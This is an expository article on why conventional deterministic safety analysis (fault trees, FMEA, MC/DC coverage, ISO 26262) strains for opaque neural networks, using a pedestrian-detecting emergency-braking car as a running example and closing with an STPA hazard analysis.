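# Safety analysis of opaque machine-learning models: why deterministic methods strain and what is proposed instead

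## What conventional safety analysis assumes about software

In safety analysis, engineers examine how a system could injure people or damage its surroundings, and whether its design keeps the chance of that acceptably low. They do this before a reactor, an aircraft, a railway signal or a car enters service, and again when the system changes. They developed these methods for machinery, and then for software that people wrote line by line from a specification. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Such a program can perform very well and still give an assessor almost nothing to read. Safety engineers therefore have to work out which older methods still apply and what could replace the others.

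In conventional safety analysis, a *hazard* is a system state that, together with certain conditions in the surroundings, leads to harm. Brakes that do not respond are a hazard, and they lead to harm if someone is standing in front of the car. The surroundings can matter as much as the fault. For example, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) ranks broken windscreen wipers as more or less serious depending on the weather. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

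Hardware fails partly at random. A manufacturer can measure the rate at which bearings wear out, but cannot predict when a given one will. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, conclude that the statistical methods of quality control that work for physical devices do not apply to software. That is a little strong, since engineers do sometimes estimate a program's failure rate from long operation, but it explains why most standards regulate how people develop and check the program.

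How strictly they do so depends on the *integrity level*, a grade for how rigorous the development and evidence must be, given the harm a failure could do. Industrial control systems have safety integrity levels (SIL), cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) and aircraft have design assurance levels (DAL). In aviation, a safety assessment of the whole system sets the level of each piece of software, from E up to A, and that level determines which objectives the developers must meet.

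### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Nuclear engineers use the term *deterministic safety analysis* in a narrow sense, for a method that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes in *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide it revised in 2019. Analysts first list the postulated initiating events, which are failures that could challenge the plant's safety functions. They group events that need similar countermeasures. For example, they treat the stopping of one main feedwater pump, the stopping of all of them and an isolable break in the feedwater system as a single case, "loss of main feedwater". They then add further failures to each case by rule. Under the single failure criterion, for example, they assume that one component of the safety systems also fails when the plant needs it. Finally, they simulate the plant's response and compare the result with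 acceptance criteria set beforehand, such as a maximum temperature for the metal cladding around the fuel or a limit on radiation dose.

Deterministic safety analysis produces a pass or a fail. The IAEA recommends stricter criteria for events that happen more often, but a companion method, probabilistic safety analysis, estimates how probable a whole accident is. Early analysts chose pessimistic values for everything, including the physical models. They rarely do so now, because blanket pessimism can hide important phenomena, and pessimistic assumptions about different parameters can cancel each other out. For the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, analysts now commonly combine realistic computer models with pessimistic assumptions about starting conditions and about which systems are available. Operations Engineer reported that, at a British trial of how to regulate AI in nuclear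 plants, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) stated that its guidance encourages a deterministic approach for the structures and components that must be most reliable.

Deterministic analysis has a broader sense when applied to software, and this is the sense that trained models strain. An analysis is deterministic in this sense if engineers specify the behaviour in advance, can trace the logic from requirement to code, and can repeat a test and get the same result. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by three nuclear regulators (Canada's CNSC, the UK's ONR and the US NRC), gives a typical example of a system analysed this way, a reactor protection system that acts when a measured quantity passes a defined limit. The paper also restates an old engineering preference for the simplest technology that will do the job, so that people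 can analyse how it fails and few types of failure remain unknown.

By this definition, a method that produces probabilities can still be deterministic. The two classical techniques for relating faults to harm are both examples. Their figures may be uncertain, but the logic connecting those figures is written down for anyone to check.

### From a fault to its effects, and back

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forwards, listing the components and the ways each can fail, then working out what each failure does to the system. NASA gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If any failure of either amplifier brought the system down, the probability of system failure would be at most about 2 in 1,000. Separating the failure modes gives a better estimate. About 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which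 do no harm on their own because the other amplifier keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier brings the system down. The last 5% cover 28 other modes whose effects are unknown, so the analyst counts them all as critical. Only 10% of each amplifier's failures therefore count as critical, which puts the probability of system failure at 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the first estimate.

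The method depends on someone being able to list the possible faults. It also considers faults one at a time, so it misses combinations of them. NASA also warns that a team can fill in the forms diligently without doing any analysis.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one undesired *top event* and handles combinations of causes. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote the original *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA's volume updates it. The analyst asks what could cause the top event, then asks the same of each cause, down to basic events such as a single component failure. Gates connect the levels of the tree. An OR gate passes a fault upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. The analyst then uses the finished tree to find the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that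 suffice to cause the top event. A cut set with one member is a weak point because that failure alone can cause the top event.

A small tree with invented figures shows the arithmetic. The top event is loss of cooling water, and it needs two things: the main pump fails, AND the backup does not start. The main pump fails at a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, roughly once in 14 months of continuous running. The backup fails to start once in a thousand demands. If the two failures are independent,

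$$10^{-4}\ \text{per hour} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour},$$

or about once in 1,100 years. Two quite ordinary pumps have become a very reliable system.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. The calculation should use the probability that the backup fails *given that the main pump has just failed*, which can be far above one in a thousand. Suppose that one main-pump failure in a hundred comes from dirty water that also disables the backup. The rate of losing both is then about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, eleven times higher, and almost all of it comes from the dirty water. Engineers call this a common cause failure. NASA tells analysts to suspect one wherever a cut set consists of identical parts, because a single manufacturing defect can disable every valve of the same make. Two computers running the same program are an extreme case.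 If an input exposes a mistake in the program, both computers make it, so the second adds no protection.

### One braking rule, traced and tested

Since duplication does so little against systematic failure, the case for conventional software rests on showing that the program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Take a car with an emergency braking function, and this rule:

*brake if (pedestrian AND in path) OR driver request*

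"Pedestrian" is true when the object ahead is a person, "in path" when the object lies where the car is going, and "driver request" when the driver presses the pedal. *Traceability* is the ability to link each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it and to the test that checks it, and back. One requirement is that the car brake for people in its path, and another is that it obey the pedal. An engineer can point directly to the words in the rule that fulfil each. Tracing backward matters as much, because it reveals any part of the rule that no requirement calls for.

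*Structural coverage* measures how much of a program's internal structure a set of tests has exercised. Its grades vary in strictness. Statement coverage requires only that every statement run at least once, and for this rule a single test in which the car brakes may be enough. Decision coverage requires the whole rule to evaluate to true in at least one test and false in another. Two tests, one with a person in the path and one with a plastic bag, would satisfy it, but the simpler rule "brake if pedestrian" would give the same results in both. Multiple condition coverage, the strictest of these, requires a test for every combination of inputs, which means eight tests for this rule and $2^n$ for $n$ inputs.

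Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) lies between these. Each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself while the others stay as they are, which in general takes at least $n+1$ tests. Three conditions need four:

| Test | Pedestrian | In path | Driver request | Correct result | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Person in the path | true | true | false | brake | The car brakes without the driver's help |
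| 2. Plastic bag in the path | false | true | false | no braking | Against test 1, "pedestrian" alone changes the result |
| 3. Person on the pavement | true | false | false | no braking | Against test 1, "in path" alone changes the result |
| 4. Person on the pavement, pedal pressed | true | false | true | brake | Against test 3, "driver request" alone changes the result |

If a programmer types OR instead of AND, the car brakes for the plastic bag and test 2 fails. If the programmer types AND instead of OR, test 1 fails. If the programmer leaves the pedal out of the rule, test 4 fails.

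The saving over eight tests is small, but it grows quickly as conditions are added. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of the logical expressions in the most critical software of five airborne systems. About four in five had a single condition, while two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

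DO-178B, the aviation guidance that their tutorial explains, requires statement coverage for software levels A to C, decision coverage for A and B, and MC/DC for A only. The tests must come from the requirements, and a coverage tool then reports which code they missed. Suppose a developer added "OR workshop mode" to the braking rule and forgot to remove it. No requirement mentions a workshop mode, so no test turns it on, and the coverage report shows that the condition's effect hasn't been demonstrated. Someone must then delete the condition or justify it with a requirement and a test. Tests written from the code would be a poor substitute, because their expected results would come from the code itself. If the braking rule mistakenly left out the pedal, those tests would all still pass.

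Full coverage does not prove that the rule is correct. If the requirements omit cyclists, the four tests pass even though the car does not brake for a cyclist. Together, the two checks give good grounds for the weaker belief that the program has the requested functions and no hidden ones. Developers put that evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

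### What a neural network computes

No one can write a rule of this sort for "pedestrian" itself. A digital image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and people appear in it at every size and posture, in raincoats, half hidden behind parked vans. Engineers use a *neural network* for the job, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, describe the usual arrangement as nodes in layers, with links from each layer to the next. A node takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that reach it and computes

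$$a = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The *weights* $w$ belong to the links and the *bias* $b$ to the node. The *activation function* $\varphi$ is a simple fixed operation; a common one replaces negative results with zero. The result $a$ passes to nodes in the next layer. Pixel values enter the first layer, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score between 0 and 1 for whether a person is present. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a network for camera images commonly has millions of weights.

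Training sets the network's weights, which start at more or less random values. In *supervised learning*, people first label a large collection of images, marking where the pedestrians are. The training algorithm runs the network on some of these images, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts each one a little accordingly. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers keep back some labelled images as validation data, to tune the set-up, and others as test data, to measure how well the finished network does on images not used to build it. If the weights stay fixed once the network is in use, the model is *static*.

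A static network is deterministic in the everyday sense because the same image gives the same output every time, apart from small rounding differences between processors. Tests are therefore repeatable. But the network doesn't meet the rest of the broad definition, because its developers specified its behaviour only through examples and nobody can trace its logic.

That second lack is *opacity*. An engineer can print out every weight in the network and follow every multiplication, but the effect of changing a weight is still hard to see. Any reader can state what the car will no longer do if the words "OR driver request" are removed from the braking rule. If one weight in a network is changed, the outputs for a great many images shift slightly, in ways that no one can predict from the number itself. The training algorithm arrived at that weight together with all the others because the whole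 set reduced the error on the training images, so the weight can't be traced to a requirement and has no documented reason. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) says that an assessor usually can't easily walk through how such a system reached a decision, and that its biases remain unclear and its malfunctions mysterious.

In an invented example, a car has a forward-facing camera, and a static neural network processes each image. The network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects and gives the box a score. Conventional software compares the score with a threshold, uses the box's position to work out whether the person is in the car's path, and applies the braking rule. If the network misses a pedestrian or detects one too late, the car may hit that person. If it reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow, the car may brake hard and the driver behind may run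 into it. The braking rule passes its four tests in either case, because each test sets "pedestrian" to true or false by hand, while on the road that value comes from the network.

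## Which steps of the analysis fail for a neural network

The static network in the camera car gives the same output for the same image, so "non-deterministic" is mostly the wrong word for it. Engineers who distrust neural networks often use the word anyway. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 49 practitioners from the car industry, aerospace and other safety-critical fields, and three of them wrote that the main challenge of machine learning was its intrinsic non-determinism. People who use the word usually mean that the network lacks some other property, and it matters which one, because different steps of the analysis rely on different properties.

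### Four properties behind one word

A program is *repeatable* if the same input always gives the same output. It is *predictable* if someone can state the output for an input that nobody has tried. It is *traceable* if its parts lead back to requirements, as those of the braking rule do. It is *explainable* if a person can give the reason for a particular output in terms that someone else can check.

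The braking rule has all four properties, but ordinary software can have some of them without the others. A cryptographic hash program turns a file into a short fingerprint. It always gives the same fingerprint for the same file, and every line of the program follows from a published specification, yet nobody can state the fingerprint of a new file without running the program. A simulation that draws fresh random numbers gives a different answer on each run, but its developers may be able to trace every line to a requirement.

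The pedestrian network's errors are easier to predict across a large set of images than on any single image. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 comparison of American and European aviation policy, that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable, because they follow the statistics of the training data. This is true across a thousand images. If the network misses 2% of the pedestrians in a large set of dusk images (an illustrative figure), it will probably miss about 2% in another set that the developers gathered in the same way. But a safety engineer can't tell from that figure which pedestrians the network will miss, or whether most of them are children in dark coats.

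### Why the order of addition matters

The same image gives the same output only if the processor does the arithmetic in the same order. Computers hold most fractional numbers in *floating point*, with a limited number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits,

$$(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1, \qquad \text{but} \qquad 10^{16} + (-10^{16} + 1) = 0.$$

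Near $10^{16}$, double-precision numbers are 2 apart. The bracket in the second sum should equal −9,999,999,999,999,999, but double precision cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to $-10^{16}$ and the 1 is lost.

A node in a network may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most large networks run on, divides them among many small units and then combines the partial sums. The result can differ whenever the order of addition changes, although according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) the differences are usually confined to the last few binary digits.

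Most of the research on this in 2025 and 2026 concerns large language models, which generate text on shared servers. Willison (2025), a programmer who follows the field, quotes a study in which the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes their varying output to the load on the server. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch changes with the traffic. A common explanation was that the GPU's units finish in a different order each time. According to the study, this is wrong because a language model's normal calculation usually contains no addition whose order depends on which unit finishes first.

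*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) isolates the effect in a small experiment that multiplied the same list of numbers by a matrix twice, first alone and then as the first entry in a batch. The two results differed slightly because the software had chosen a different *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Given the same kernel and the same inputs, the output is identical to the last bit. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) therefore treats the influence of the batch separately from variation between identical runs. The solution is to write kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch, and *DiFR* (2025) reports that these give identical results as long as the model, the software and the device stay the same.

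A change of device is harder to deal with. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a single GPU normally repeats its results, but different generations of GPU may use different kernels. Software settings intended to ensure determinism help only partly because, as *EigenAI* (2026) points out, they cover only some operations.

The car's developers have an easier job than the operator of a language model. If the chip processes one camera image at a time, the batch size never changes, and the developers can freeze the chip, libraries and kernels. They can also convert the network's values to integers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as no total is too large to store. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) takes this approach for the small processors common in embedded devices.

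Developers usually test in the laboratory on large GPUs, which can give slightly different results from the car's chip. For example, a pedestrian could score 0.5000001 on the laboratory machine and 0.4999999 on the chip, on either side of a 0.5 threshold. One changed result seldom matters, because another image arrives a fraction of a second later, but the tests then describe a slightly different program from the one on the road. Bezzecchi and colleagues list such discrepancies among their concerns, and report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects an impact analysis whenever the platform changes. Controlling these differences is ordinary engineering and makes the network repeatable, but it doesn't make the network easier to predict, trace or explain afterwards.

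### From written intent to a million pictures

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, relies on a complete specification of each component, so that engineers can check every stage of the design against the one before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) takes up an argument by Spanfelner and colleagues that some functions, such as recognising pedestrians, may be impossible to specify completely.

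*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) illustrates the difficulty of specifying what a pedestrian is. It suggests that an object is very likely a pedestrian if it is standing and has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. This rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. A program that applied it would also need definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to write in terms of pixels than a definition of "pedestrian". The paper also suggests that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. Nearly all pedestrians meet this condition, but so do many other objects, including most dustbins.

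The developers express their intent through labelled images. Unlike a specification, which covers every input that fits its terms, including inputs nobody imagined, a training set covers only its own members. The network's behaviour on everything else is whatever the training happened to produce. Omissions are also harder to notice. An assessor can read a list of requirements and see that it doesn't mention cyclists, but there is no such list to reveal that a million images include nobody lying in the road. The developers also can't count training as a check of the result, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the outputs agree with the labels.

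### Nothing to link, and nothing left to cover

In *Explainability First!* (2019), Borg asks where a trace link from a safety requirement to a neural network should end. It could end at the code that calls the machine-learning library, the model, its layer layout, the weights or particular training images, and he suspects that assessors will want several of these. A link to the whole model is easy to make but nearly useless, because "brake for children" and "do not brake for plastic bags" would both lead to the same few million numbers. Links to training images are more informative, because someone can count the pictures of children, but they show only what the developers supplied, not what the network learned from it. Tracing backward from the network to find functions that nobody requested also fails, because all the weights take part in everything the network does and none can be identified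 as a separate function.

Structural coverage, the other guard against hidden functions, is trivially easy to achieve for a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the nodes to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The code that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and any image passes through all of them. The common activation function contains a decision with only one condition (whether the result is negative), and a single image will almost certainly produce both outcomes among the thousands of nodes, which satisfies even MC/DC. Coverage would also be 100% for a network with random weights, because training changes the weights but not the code.

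For *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) interviewed two functional safety experts about such gaps. They concluded that full branch coverage is irrelevant for a neural network, and that testers should look at how sensitive its output is to disturbances. Researchers have since proposed coverage measures for the network's nodes.

### One part, one failure mode

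Failure mode and effects analysis worked for NASA's two amplifiers because the analyst could separate the harmless failure modes from the critical ones. An analyst cannot do this for a neural network, because engineers do not assign its nodes separate jobs and nearly all the weights jointly produce each wrong output.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning brings its own kinds of fault, in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. But these faults can only raise the error rate, and the resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails. They conclude that the standard's existing rules for failure analysis still apply.

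An analyst can treat a neural network as a single part that may miss a pedestrian, report one who isn't there, or draw the bounding box in the wrong place, and then work out how each error affects the car. But the analyst can't go a level down and determine which internal fault would cause a miss, how likely that fault is, or whether something else would catch it. The network therefore remains a single basic event in the fault tree, with no smaller events from which to calculate its probability.

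### Why a pass says little about its neighbours

A test is useful mainly for what it implies about untested inputs. When a conventional program takes a number, such as the car's speed, testers can find its limits in the requirements or the code and try values just below and above them. Between those limits the program follows the same path, so one test can stand for many. A network also has boundaries at which its answer changes, but testers can't find them by reading the requirements or the code. A boundary may lie very close to an image that the network handles correctly, so the network may fail on a nearly identical image.

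An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The arithmetic of a single node suggests how so small a change can have so large an effect. Suppose that a node takes 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and that its weights all have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Someone shifts every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random. Most of the shifts cancel out, and the node's sum typically moves by about

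$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01.$$

An attacker who knows the weights does better by raising every pixel that has a positive weight and lowering every pixel that has a negative one. All the shifts now push the sum the same way, and it moves by

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 1.$$

No pixel has changed more than it did under random noise, but the effect is a hundred times larger, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The figures are invented and a real network has many layers, but the example shows how a network could pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail on an image that looks the same to a person.

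Adversarial examples limit how much a test proves, even for a car that nobody attacks. An image on which the network fails can be almost identical to one it handles correctly, so the tester needs some further reason to believe that the images around a tested one are safe. However, rain and dirt do not alter pixels according to the network's weights, as an attacker can, and the practitioners in the survey by Borg and colleagues rated adversarial attacks as slightly less urgent than the other challenges.

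### A small correction changes everything

Suppose a network fails to detect cyclists. In a conventional program, an engineer would add a condition to the relevant rule, follow the trace links to see what else uses it, and repeat the tests that the change affects. The network's developers would instead add 5,000 images of cyclists and retrain it. Retraining may adjust every weight, and the new network could detect cyclists better but children worse.

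Retraining a neural network can produce a very different model, a property Salay and colleagues call instability. Training usually finds one of many possible solutions, which may differ greatly in structure even when they behave alike. A slightly different training set can lead to another solution, and so can retraining on the same one. A change in the starting values alone can be enough. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the initial weights produced a vastly different final model. Salay and colleagues conclude that developers will find it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Strictly speaking, test results from before retraining apply only to the old network.

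### Counting the gap in ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how much of a safety standard these failures affect. By their count, the software part of the standard's 2011 edition lists 75 techniques, 34 of which concern individual units of code. They sorted those 34 into three groups. Some apply directly to a network, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. A few of these do look inside the unit; for example, engineers can inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people read through the code. About 40% of the 34 do not apply at all, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a set of weights.

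A simple count gives that naming rule the same importance as a formal proof. In their longer report a year later, Salay and Czarnecki gave a method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it merely recommends it, and calculated

$$S = \frac{\text{total weight of the methods that still apply}}{\text{total weight of all the methods}}$$

for each integrity level. They did this separately for verification, in which people or tools examine the design and the code, and for testing. The averages over the four levels were:

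| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Opacity alone rules out three quarters of verification but barely affects testing. Testing suffers when there is no specification, because testers then can't derive the correct result. Some of the problems people blame on opacity therefore come from the missing specification, and a perfectly readable network would still have them. Readability would still help, as Salay and Czarnecki note, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians, so anyone reading through a pedestrian detector could recognise bad logic without a specification.

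The pedestrian network has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. The table has no row for this case, but a method that fails when one of them is missing also fails when both are, so the scores can be at most 0.26 and 0.52. All these figures rest on the authors' yes-or-no judgements about each method. The report counts 83 methods, eight more than the earlier publication, probably because the earlier count left out the eight coding guidelines.

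Henriksson and colleagues are more optimistic about the same material. The standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 unit-level methods at ASIL D, the most demanding level, and they list only seven of those 27 as needing adaptation. They assume that methods meant to make code easier to read, such as initialising variables, carry over to units that contain machine learning. This is true of the code around the network, but the main difficulty is in the network itself.

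Salay and Czarnecki also found a conflict that the scores don't reflect. Under ISO 26262, every failed test of a software unit is serious, whatever the integrity level, but a network nearly always fails on some of its test images. The standard allows hardware a very low failure rate, because nobody can eliminate random faults. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with Swedish car and truck makers and engineering firms, and the participants asked whether one could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the hardware targets. They left the question open. The obstacle is that the network's failures are systematic, so it will miss the same person in the same picture every time. One can still ask how often such pictures come up on the road, but that frequency depends on the road as much as on the network.

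The workshops left other questions unsettled, including what full coverage would mean for a network and which measure of accuracy should go into a requirement. Borg and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, and that closing the gap would probably take new standards. In their survey of 49 practitioners in July and August 2017, 29 said their organisations regarded the verification of machine learning as particularly hard, and 10 believed their organisations were well prepared for it. The respondents were a convenience sample, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey is best read as a record of attitudes in the industry at the time.

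Aviation engineers arrived at a similar list. In 2021, SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE jointly issued a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988/ER-022), which assesses whether the standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concludes that traditional methods of development assurance do not give enough confidence on their own. The statement raises problems with requirements, traceability and explanation. It also raises the problem that conventional software connected to a network, such as the camera car's braking rule, has to allow for the network's uncertainty. Four years later, Bezzecchi and colleagues still listed requirements, traceability, coverage and robustness as obstacles to certification.

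### Is conventional software any easier to understand?

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that large conventional programs also baffle their makers. Operating systems and databases have long done so, and a badly formatted update to one security tool brought down a large share of the world's computers, disrupting transport and financial markets. Kroll and colleagues think developers have abandoned requirements engineering because they believe machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. They also think AI systems are easier to assess than people suppose.

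This is a good answer to anyone who compares networks with an ideal program that nobody has written, but it is weaker against safety-critical software. Kroll and colleagues themselves observe that developers trace requirements carefully to the implementation only where software is highly regulated, as in flight control and medical devices. Conventional safety analysis is meant for those programs. An office program has no trace links because nobody paid for them, and a patient team could add them later, but even a team with unlimited time and money would not currently know how to do the same for a network's weights. Engineers who find the faulty line in a conventional program can also correct it and argue that the correction affects only certain functions, which they cannot argue after retraining a network.

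A stronger argument for the opposing view is that much of the process never depended on reading the software. Salay and colleagues found that machine learning affected only two of the ten parts of ISO 26262, those containing hazard analysis and software development. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise expect the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system and the standards for the software and hardware that run a finished model to stay largely the same. Engineers must still analyse the brakes, the camera and the power supply. Configuration control matters more, because it has to identify the training data, the network's layout and the learning algorithm as well as the code. Borg and colleagues note that a book from a NASA-sponsored project had already recommended this in 2006.

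The existing process has even accommodated a neural network in an aircraft. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration on how to show that it complies with the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. But the case was favourable, because the function has a low assurance level, D, and the pilot makes the decision. The network also does the same job as a slower conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply the right answer for any test. The pedestrian detector has no such algorithm, and an emergency brake acts before anyone can review the decision.

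The unaffected parts of the process also rely on the software part for one of their inputs. Salay and Czarnecki describe the principle behind ISO 26262 as the belief that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failure to an acceptable level. For the camera car, analysts can draw a fault tree for failing to brake for a pedestrian, and they know how to handle the branches for the brakes, the camera and the power supply. The tree also includes the basic event "the network misses the pedestrian", for which they would normally point to the methods the developers followed. By Salay and Czarnecki's scores, about half of the testing methods and three quarters of the verification methods are no longer available for this purpose. The event sits under an OR gate, so a miss alone causes the failure to brake, however reliable the brakes are.

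## Finding hazards when the model's logic cannot be read

An analyst cannot break the event "the network misses the pedestrian" into smaller events inside the network, but can still ask when a miss would occur and what would let it become a collision. Most of the causes are outside the network, in the light on the road, the choice of training images, the software that turns bounding boxes into brake commands, and the driver. An engineer can examine these without reading the network's weights.

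Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that conventional software had already made this change of direction necessary. Fault trees and FMEA examine a system part by part, which works only if the parts behave the same together as they do alone. One counterexample in the handbook is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the engineers had the software already running by then to even out the load on the processor. The software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed.

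*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach, treats safety as a control problem. Harm occurs when whatever should keep the system within safe limits gives the wrong command, or when a correct command has no effect.

### Commands, feedback and four ways to go wrong

The analysis starts from *losses*, outcomes that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the camera car, there are two:

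- L-1: someone outside the car dies or is injured.
- L-2: someone in this car or the one behind dies or is injured.

The analyst then names the hazards that could lead to them. These must be states of the whole system, so "camera failure" doesn't qualify, because it is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten, and avoiding the word "unsafe" in it, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means. Two will do here:

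- H-1: the car comes closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance (L-1).
- H-2: the car slows harder than the traffic behind can allow for (L-2).

Negating each hazard gives a *safety constraint*, such as "the car must stay at least its stopping distance from any person in its path". The hazards and constraints so far don't refer to a neural network and would also apply to a car with no automation.

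The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of what commands what and what information comes back. A *controller* sends commands, receives feedback and keeps a *process model*, a record of the state of what it controls. In the camera car, the wheels and the road are at the bottom of the diagram. The brakes act on the wheels, and the braking software commands the brakes. A sensor sends the software the wheel speed, while the camera and the network send it boxes and scores. The software's process model has only a few entries, including the car's speed and whether a person is in the path. The driver is above the software, watches the road and the dashboard, and can press the pedal or switch the function off. The developers are at the top. They choose the training images, set the threshold and release updates, and they learn how the car behaves from tests and owners' reports.

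The network therefore appears as a source of feedback, next to the wheel-speed sensor. An analyst needs to know what the network sends and how the braking software interprets it, but not how the network computes a score. Another analyst might draw the network as part of the controller. Leveson and Thomas expect mistakes about what counts as control to do little harm, because a problem that the analyst doesn't examine as a command comes up later as faulty feedback.

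The analyst now takes each command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. An *unsafe control action* belongs to one of four types, shown here for the command to brake:

| Type | Unsafe control action in the camera car | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not command braking while a person is in the path and the driver is not braking | H-1 |
| Given when it does harm | The software commands full braking while the path is clear and another car is close behind | H-2 |
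| Wrong time or order | The software commands braking only after the distance to a person in the path has fallen below the stopping distance | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The software stops commanding braking while the car is still moving towards a person in its path | H-1 |

Each entry needs its context because the same command can save a pedestrian in one situation and cause a rear-end collision in another. The context has to be the actual state of the road, not the software's record of it. Braking too weakly counts as the second type because the software gives a command with the wrong value.

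Timing can matter as much as detection. Suppose that the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and can slow down at 7 m/s² (illustrative figures). Its braking distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 13.8\ \text{m}.$$

If the network first reports a person at exactly that distance, and the software waits half a second for more images to confirm the report, the car travels another 6.9 metres before it brakes. It then hits the person at about 35 km/h, even though the network made no mistake.

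The first row of the table must stay even though the driver could brake, because STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the driver is looking elsewhere.

### From a missing command to a low sun

The last step is to work backwards from each unsafe control action to *loss scenarios*, which explain how it could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. The controller may break down, its algorithm may be flawed, another controller may send it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong.

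In one scenario, the brake command is missing because the process model is wrong. The software has recorded a clear path while a woman is crossing, because the network sent no box with a score above the threshold. It is late afternoon in October, and glare from the sun just above the road behind her reduces her to a thin dark shape. The camera is working to its specification, but the training set contains very few images like this because the developers recorded most of the set on summer days between ten and four. The test images came from the same drives, so the network's test score did not reveal this gap. The braking software also treats "no box" as "no person" and receives no signal that half the image is unusable.

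No one can confirm from the weights that the network would miss her, so the developers have to check that guess with real images. The analyst can inspect the other steps in the scenario, however, and each suggests a constraint. The developers must include low sun in both the training and the test images. The camera must report glare to the braking software, and the software must not treat a blinded area as clear. The last two constraints would help with any miss that glare causes, even if the analyst is wrong about the training data.

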